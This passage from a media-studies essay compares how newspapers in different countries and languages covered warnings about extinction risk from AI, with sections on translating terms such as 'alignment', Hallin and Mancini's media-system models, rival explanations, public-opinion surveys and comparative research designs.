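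The press release was most useful to American reporters. It included a national poll in which 5% of Americans supported unregulated development and 64% opposed superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. It named no signatory from China or Japan. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter later celebrated "worldwide coverage", but the six news organisations it listed were all American or British. The institute may simply have chosen outlets it thought its subscribers would recognise.

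Journalists and signatories disagreed even in English about what the statement demanded. A signatory's column in The Conversation, which Asia Times republished, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which reported over 50,000 signatures, called it a moratorium. Russell, who also signed, said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. Bloomberg's opening paragraphs mentioned the condition about scientific consensus but not the one about public support. They also described superintelligence as "vastly" more capable than humans, which sounds more remote than the institute's definition.

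Each of these versions would lead to a different demand in translation. Researchers comparing coverage across languages should therefore record which English text each report used before attributing a change to the translation.

Time zones are another complication. Bloomberg published its report one minute after midnight in New York, when it was early afternoon in Tokyo. Japanese morning newspapers couldn't print the news until the 23rd. A study would need to cover at least several days, and preferably a week or two, to also include editorials and follow-up interviews.

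### How the vocabulary translates

The two warnings of 2023 spread fear of AI more directly than they spread the specialists' vocabulary. The terms "existential risk", "superintelligence" and "alignment" (getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend) do not appear in the extinction statement or in the main text of the pause letter. The letter does use "aligned" once, in a list of eight qualities that AI systems should have. Most of its specialist vocabulary is in the notes, which cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and in the signatories' affiliations, such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

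Reporters supplied some of the vocabulary themselves. Roose changed "risk of extinction" to "existential threat" in his first sentence, so anyone translating his article would have had to translate that phrase too. The table gives common translations of the three terms, with the Chinese and Japanese in Latin letters.

| English | German | French | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *existenzielles Risiko* | *risque existentiel* | *shengcun fengxian* or *cunzai fengxian* | *sonbō risuku* or *jitsuzonteki risuku* |
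| Superintelligence | *Superintelligenz* | *superintelligence* | *chaoji zhineng* | *chōchinō* |
| Alignment | *Ausrichtung*, or the English word | *alignement* | *duiqi* | *araimento* |

"Superintelligence" keeps its meaning best in translation, because all four languages can attach a prefix meaning "super" to a word for intelligence. Of the Chinese versions of "existential risk", *shengcun fengxian*, meaning a risk to survival, is fairly clear. *Cunzai fengxian* can mean a risk to existence, but it is also the usual way to write "there are risks", so a researcher who searched for it would find articles about unrelated risks such as faulty lifts and doubtful investments.

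"Alignment" changes the most in translation. The German *Ausrichtung* usually means orientation, as in a company's strategy. The French *alignement* has a political meaning because of the non-aligned countries of the Cold War, so in an article about dependence on American AI it could suggest loyalty to Washington. The Chinese *duiqi* describes lining up text on a page, and office workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree. Japanese drivers know *araimento* from having their wheels adjusted. A newcomer could not tell from any of these words that the problem is a machine with the wrong goals.

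Neither available translation of the pause letter's "aligned" conveys that an AI system's goals should match what people want. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine* used *abgestimmter*, which means "better coordinated" or "better tuned". The Future of Life Institute's own Arabic version uses *muttasiqa*, or "consistent", but an AI system could be consistent in pursuing a goal that nobody wanted. The Arabic title also calls for laboratories to stop their experiments rather than pause them, so even the campaign's own translation strengthened the demand.

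### Routes into other languages

The warnings probably spread fastest through news agencies, because one translation can reach many newspapers. The French report in Le Progrès Égyptien shows how agencies could also spread a small change in meaning. The word "extinction" appears in its first sentence about the statement, but in the next, which contains the main quotation, the global priority is fighting "risks linked to AI". An editor who cut the first sentence would turn a warning about extinction into one about AI risks in general.

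Republished columns largely keep the writer's vocabulary. *El Confidencial* in Spain republished a *Wall Street Journal* article, and Asia Times republished the column from The Conversation. Interviews give researchers even more control over the terms. After the pause letter, members of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) discussed it on several BBC programmes and with *The Irish Times*, according to CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*. A reporter who gives their affiliation has to print or translate the words "existential risk", whatever the interview is about.

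Governments can also turn a campaign's wording into official language. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, 2025) reports that Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the extinction statement's sentence to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. Interpreters translate speeches there into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, but not German or Japanese. The Bletchley summit similarly brought "frontier AI" into official use, a term Axios traced to OpenAI, Meta and regulators.

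### Evidence of borrowing

A term may appear in several languages because journalists borrowed it, which researchers call diffusion, or because writers in each country came up with it independently. Counts alone can't show which happened. The ten newspapers in *An Alien in the Newsroom* published 44 AI headlines in November 2022 and 446 in May 2023. A phrase that appeared in a constant share of those headlines would have appeared about ten times as often in May 2023, even if the warnings had no effect on its use.

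The date when each newspaper first used a term would be more informative, but researchers would have to search well before 2023. Translations of Bostrom's book had already introduced the word "superintelligence" to German, French, Chinese and Japanese readers. If a newspaper first used the word in a review of the book, the pause letter may have revived it but didn't introduce it. If many newspapers first used a term within a few days of a warning, that would be much stronger evidence of the warning's influence, especially if the articles credited a news agency or quoted a signatory.

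Copied passages, especially copied oddities, are the best evidence of where a report's text came from. The Business Standard's report on the extinction statement puts the codes MSFT.O and GOOGL.O after the names of Microsoft and Google. Reuters uses the same code for Google in its own reports. A journalist in Dhaka writing from scratch would have had no reason to add these codes, so the text almost certainly came from Reuters.

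Unusual translations can also point to a shared source. Two German newspapers could easily have chosen *Superintelligenz* independently, because there is hardly any other translation. If they both translated "aligned" as *abgestimmter*, one probably copied the other or both used the same agency or translation program. Checking the rest of the passage would help identify the source.

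## Media-system theory and its rival explanations

Shared agency copy can explain why newspapers in different countries print similar reports. The best-known explanation of why they differ comes from Hallin and Mancini (2004), in *Comparing Media Systems*. They compared the news media of 18 democracies in Western Europe and North America on four dimensions:

- the newspaper market, meaning how early a mass-circulation press developed and how many people read it
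- political parallelism, meaning how closely news organisations line up with parties and political camps
- professionalism, meaning how far journalists share standards and work independently
- the role of the state as an owner, funder and regulator of the media

The countries fell into three groups. In the liberal model, commercial newspapers dominate, their ties to parties are weak, and the state has a fairly small role. In the democratic corporatist model of northern continental Europe, many people read newspapers, commercial papers long coexisted with party ones, and the state is active but legally limited. In the polarised pluralist model of southern Europe, newspapers reach a smaller, elite readership, the press is deeply involved in politics, journalistic professionalism is weaker, and the state intervenes heavily.

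No country fits its model perfectly.

| Country | Closest model | Where it departs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Liberal | Very little; the state's role is smaller than in other liberal countries |
| Britain | Liberal, partway to democratic corporatist | Highly partisan newspapers and strong public broadcasting |
| Germany | Democratic corporatist | No press subsidies, and a history of sharp ideological conflict |
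| France | Polarised pluralist, partway to democratic corporatist | More newspaper readers than in other Mediterranean countries |
| Spain | Polarised pluralist | Less state support for the media than in Italy |

The theory is about the press and politics, not technology, so any prediction about AI coverage is an extrapolation. Hallin and Mancini also called their work exploratory and said they had not tested their causal hypotheses.

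### Revisions and state-directed media

Later researchers have redrawn the groups. Ten years after the book, *Hallin and Mancini Revisited* (Brüggemann, Engesser and colleagues) turned its framework into standardised measurements and found four types of Western media system instead of three. *Building Empirical Typologies with QCA* (Castro-Herrero, Engesser and Brüggemann) used a method that also identifies borderline countries. *Rethinking Hallin and Mancini Beyond the West* (Castro Herrero, Humprecht and colleagues, 2017) extended the framework to 11 EU members in Central and Eastern Europe. The grouping matters because a prediction about liberal systems could fail just because a researcher classified Britain as liberal.

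Hallin and Mancini warned that their models would need considerable adaptation outside the West. Their 2012 volume on non-Western systems includes chapters on Brazil, China, Russia and South Africa.

State-directed media fit the four dimensions better than they fit the three models. State control is a matter of degree even in democracies, and Hallin and Mancini cite French state broadcasting under Charles de Gaulle and Britain's Official Secrets Act as examples of an authoritarian tradition. But the models assume that several parties compete. Where one party governs permanently, ties to the party and control by the state are nearly the same, so a Chinese newspaper's closeness to the Communist Party can't produce the left-right split that party ties may produce in France.

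Meyen, who developed a separate typology, treats media structures as an effect of the surrounding society, not as a cause of content. If that is right, a country's politics could shape both its media system and its AI coverage, so the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

### Predictions that could fail

Newspapers that compete for readers have a reason to print dramatic warnings, so extinction should come up more often in liberal media systems than elsewhere. The newspapers with the highest scores on the AI anxiety index were British and American, which fits this prediction. But the three American dailies in *Disappointment or hype?* put current impacts ahead of speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI tools, so the choice of sources may matter more than competition for readers.

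The regional figures for existential risk can't settle the question, because nearly all of the European articles came from Britain and Ireland, which have liberal media systems like those in North America. A better test would compare newspapers within one country that depend on advertising with those that depend on subscriptions, since dramatic headlines probably earn more for the first group. So far, the evidence contradicts the prediction for elite American newspapers, but the prediction hasn't been tested for the most commercial outlets.

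Close ties between newspapers and parties should split risk coverage along political lines. The evidence partly supports this. French newspapers divided roughly this way after 2020, and British ones did so in 2018 but not clearly in 2023. In the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues found larger differences between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in Europe than in any other region. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 52.1% of articles from left-leaning European outlets, compared with 34.3% of all European articles. But those outlets supplied only 2.5% of the European sample.

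Hallin and Mancini classed the US press as only weakly tied to parties, so its coverage should show little division. Allaham and colleagues' six-country study, however, found sharp differences, though these did not progress steadily from left to right. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 35–40% of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-centre outlets, but in only 25.7% of those from right-leaning outlets. The widest gap was between right-centre and right-leaning outlets, which are adjacent on the scale. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets covered misinformation at almost the same rate, 21.6% and 20.8%.

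This may weaken the classification more than the prediction. Hallin and Mancini published their book before *HotAir* and the *Daily Caller* existed, and they stressed that media systems change. The American division may also reflect strong opinions more than parties. Across the 27 countries, outlets with the least political bias covered nearly every type of risk less than outlets at either end of the scale.

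If the state directs news coverage, state media should follow official policy on AI risk more closely than other media do, and rarely dispute it. Individual Chinese articles are consistent with this, such as the Xinhua commentary that elaborated on Xi's metaphor of the galloping horse. But British newspapers also repeated Rishi Sunak's warnings, and Japanese editorials followed their government's AI plan. The prediction would fail if Chinese outlets called for slower development as often after the foreign ministry rejected the idea in September 2026 as they had before. Nobody has counted these calls, so the prediction is untested.

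Professionalism doesn't lead to a clear prediction. A careful journalist might avoid the subject of extinction because it is speculative, or cover it prominently because eminent scientists are worried about it.

### Six rival explanations

Other explanations don't depend on the media system at all, or do so only indirectly.

| Explanation | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Location of AI companies | Newspapers cover domestic companies differently from foreign ones | Supported for attention, untested for catastrophic risk |
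| National AI policy | Coverage changes when policy changes | Supported for volume and topics, untested for catastrophic risk |
| General news negativity | Countries with gloomy AI news have gloomy news on other subjects | Supported for tone, untested for catastrophic risk |
| Foreign news agencies | Newspapers that depend on agencies resemble foreign newspapers | Untested |
| Public opinion | Coverage rises and falls with public concern | Contradicted by one survey's overall trend, untested within countries |
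| Language | Outlets that share a language resemble each other across borders | Untested |

Newspapers write more about domestic companies, as *Le Monde* did about Mistral. Editors might play down risks to protect a national champion, or they might quote more warnings because the people giving them are nearby. Researchers would have to choose one prediction in advance, since together they fit almost any result.

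A few American executives also dominate AI news in other countries. In *Perceptions of AI*, a report for the media-monitoring company Carma, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles from 45 markets in the first half of 2026. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei received 75% of the coverage of the ten most prominent chief executives, while Arthur Mensch of Mistral received 1%. If newspapers everywhere quote the same three people, the location of their companies can't explain much of the difference between countries.

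Policy clearly affects when newspapers write about AI. French and German coverage both grew around the time of their national AI strategies in 2018. But news can also influence policy, since public alarm in early 2023 may have helped bring about the Bletchley summit.

General negativity has the best evidence of the six, because Piper and Pearman compared AI news with other news from the same outlets. They acknowledge that their observational study can't establish a causal pathway. *Negativity and Misinformation* (Soroka and Wlezien, 2026) offers independent evidence of negativity in American news. It compares more than 20 years of transcripts from six American broadcasters with unemployment data, and suggests that a bias towards the negative accounts for much of the inaccuracy in news on many subjects. There are no comparable data for judging whether coverage of human extinction is too negative.

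Negativity may be part of the media-system explanation rather than a rival to it. If commercial competition makes all news gloomier, negativity is one way a media system affects AI coverage. India complicates this idea, because its newspapers are mostly private and compete for readers, yet the English-language ones are fairly upbeat.

It is also hard to explain rapid change by a lasting national habit. *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* found *The New York Times* more optimistic about AI than several European outlets, whereas more recent studies describe American coverage as unusually negative. The earlier study's sample was tiny, so this is only weak evidence of a reversal. But if the reversal was real, neither a slow-changing media system nor a fixed preference for bad news could explain it alone.

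News agencies would make coverage more alike, so they could explain national differences only if some countries relied on them more than others. Paganoni and Becerra note that syndicated news circulates between countries, but narratives often differ in emphasis. The low share of African coverage that mentions existential risk counts against this explanation if Nigerian newspapers reprint a lot of Reuters copy, although their editors may choose other stories from the agency. Researchers could remove every article credited to an agency and see whether the gaps between countries widen.

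Most large comparisons can't test the effect of language because they include only English-language outlets. A shared language can't cause differences among these outlets, but it may well make them more similar to each other than the non-English newspapers in their countries are.

### Coverage and public concern

Sanchis used Carma's figures to make a rough comparison between news coverage of AI and a public opinion survey of 6,300 people in 19 markets. Between 2025 and the first half of 2026, positive coverage fell from 57% to 47% and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%, but public trust in AI rose from 26% to 30%.

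News coverage and public opinion also differed on particular issues. More than a third of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with autonomous weapons, even though coverage of them was overwhelmingly negative. News articles most often assigned responsibility for AI's future to governments and regulators (35%), but only 10% of respondents said governments should be most responsible for AI's mistakes and harms. Part of that gap may come from the slight difference in what the two figures measure.

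Media emphasis on loss of control can change within months. In 2025, AI operating beyond human oversight was the leading risk in the coverage Carma analysed. In the first half of 2026, cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. Middle East AI News reported that audiences in 2025 prioritised safety, preventing misuse and cybersecurity, and that the media underemphasised these concerns.

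Although newspapers and readers differ in the combined figures, the countries whose newspapers express the most worry could still have the most worried readers. But Carma surveyed only 300 people in most countries, which gives each of those national percentages a margin of error of up to 5.7 points, too large to detect small differences between countries.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. More people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in every country except Britain. The British result fits the anxious headlines in British newspapers, but the American result doesn't fit the coverage in *The New York Times*, which also had one of the highest anxiety scores.

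Even a perfect match between coverage and public worry wouldn't show which causes the other. Frightening articles could worry readers, or editors could print what readers already worry about. Editors and readers could also be reacting to the same event, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. Sanchis also suggests that people increasingly judge AI by using it instead of by headlines. In the six countries, the share of people who used generative AI every week rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

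Researchers could measure coverage and public concern every month to see which changes first. That would help, but if editors correctly guessed what readers were about to worry about, their coverage would seem to have caused the worry.

### Similar rankings across regions

Coverage may differ less between countries than these theories assume. In the 27-country study, the same two categories, societal risks and legal and rights-related risks, ranked first and second in every region. The lower rankings varied a little. Content safety came third in the Middle East, with 15.6% of articles. Allaham and colleagues write that existential risks ranked fourth in Europe, but their figures put them fifth, with 9.0%, behind content safety with 11.5%.

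Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared pressures on the English-language press may explain why its coverage is similar. They call this similarity "isomorphism", the tendency of organisations under the same pressures to become alike, even if their owners, laws and governments differ.

Research in other languages gives this idea some support. Before ChatGPT, business was a leading theme of AI coverage in Britain, Germany and France, which each represent one of Hallin and Mancini's three models. According to the University of Manchester, American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers showed a similar mixture of fascination and criticism up to 2023.

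Hallin and Mancini expected some convergence. They thought Western media systems differed much less in 2004 than in 1970, and that European ones were moving towards the liberal model, especially after commercial broadcasting spread in the 1980s. Allowing for convergence makes the theory hard to refute, since differences between countries support the three models and similarities support convergence. A researcher would need to say beforehand which differences should have disappeared and which should remain.

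Similar rankings could also have simpler causes. "Societal risks" is such a broad category that it would probably come first in almost any newspaper. AI companies sell the same products around the world, so some of the harms are bound to be the same. Coverage of local harms would help show whether the rankings are similar because countries experience the same harms or because their newspapers face the same pressures. If Kenyan newspapers ignored Kenyan data labellers but wrote at length about Hollywood screenwriters, pressures on the press would be the more likely explanation.

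### Ten countries and six explanations

The political scientist Arend Lijphart described a basic difficulty of comparative research as "many variables, few cases". The AI anxiety index illustrates this problem. Even if British and American newspapers do have more anxious headlines than German, French and Spanish ones, the difference could come from the two countries' liberal media systems, their shared language or their leading AI laboratories. All three explanations predict the same split, so more articles from the same five countries wouldn't help to choose between them.

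With ten countries and six explanations, a statistical model can look impressive by accident. Even if the six explanations were random numbers with no connection to coverage, a standard regression would on average explain 67% of the variation between the countries:

expected share explained = number of explanations / (number of countries − 1) = 6 / 9

With 100 countries, the figure would be about 6%. The regression also does not have to include all six explanations, so a researcher who tried several combinations and reported only the best one would often find one that seemed to explain the differences in coverage.

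Castro-Herrero and colleagues classified media systems using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that records which conditions each country has and looks for combinations that go with a particular result. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, so a study of ten countries leaves at least 54 combinations without an example. The method can show what the ten countries have in common, but researchers have to guess what would happen in the missing combinations.

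The countries also aren't independent cases. Hallin and Mancini point out that Britain exported its political and media institutions to Ireland, Canada and the United States, and that France strongly influenced Italy, Spain and Portugal. The same pattern in Britain and Ireland is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in two unrelated countries.

Small comparisons are better at ruling out explanations. The sociologist Jeffrey Alexander suggested that American journalism became professionally independent because the United States, unlike France and Britain, never had a mass labour press. Hallin and Mancini rejected this because northern European countries had developed both strong labour newspapers and independent journalists. Similarly, India's private newspapers are upbeat about AI, which is evidence against the idea that such coverage depends on state direction.

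### Designs that separate the explanations

Switzerland has one national government but several languages, so researchers could use it to separate the effects of national policy and language. They could compare German-language newspapers in Zurich with French-language ones in Geneva, then compare each group with newspapers in Germany and France. Suppose warnings about loss of control appeared in 5% of AI articles in Zurich and Germany and 9% in Geneva and France. National policy would be a poor explanation for the difference, because Zurich and Geneva have the same federal government. If coverage in Zurich and Geneva were similar but differed from coverage in Germany and France, that would count against language as the explanation.

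Even this comparison wouldn't isolate language completely. People in Geneva can follow news from France and people in Zurich can follow news from Germany, so each group may also pick up different ideas from abroad. Newspapers in the two cities may also have different owners, readers and political traditions. Comparing newspapers with the same publisher would remove the difference in ownership, but researchers would need to exclude articles the newspapers had translated from each other.

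Belgium offers a similar comparison between French-language and Dutch-language newspapers. Quebec might be more useful, because Hallin and Mancini note that its media differ from those in the rest of Canada. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn about extinction from AI, also lives there. If Montreal newspapers covered the subject more than those in Paris and Toronto, the presence of a prominent local scientist would explain the difference better than language or national policy.

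Another approach is to follow one country before and after a policy change, which keeps its language and most of its media system constant. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. Suppose the share of AI articles about loss of control fell from 7% to 5% in American newspapers over the following months, and from 6% to 5.5% in English-language Canadian ones. The estimated effect of the change would be the American fall minus the Canadian one:

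(5 − 7) − (5.5 − 6) = −1.5 percentage points

This calculation assumes that coverage in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful because DeepSeek released its R1 model on the same day, and American newspapers may have paid more attention to a Chinese rival than Canadian ones did. Checking whether coverage in the two countries had moved together in earlier months would help show how believable the assumption is, but it couldn't remove the effect of DeepSeek.

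Argentina may offer a cleaner test of whether policy affects which AI risks journalists report. On 4 June 2026, President Javier Milei proposed light regulation and "non-human corporations" run by AI agents. Researchers could compare Argentine newspapers with Chilean ones, which are also in Spanish, before and after the announcement. They should analyse articles about the proposal separately, since a president's plan will attract coverage almost anywhere. A change in how Argentine journalists wrote about other AI news would be better evidence of an effect.
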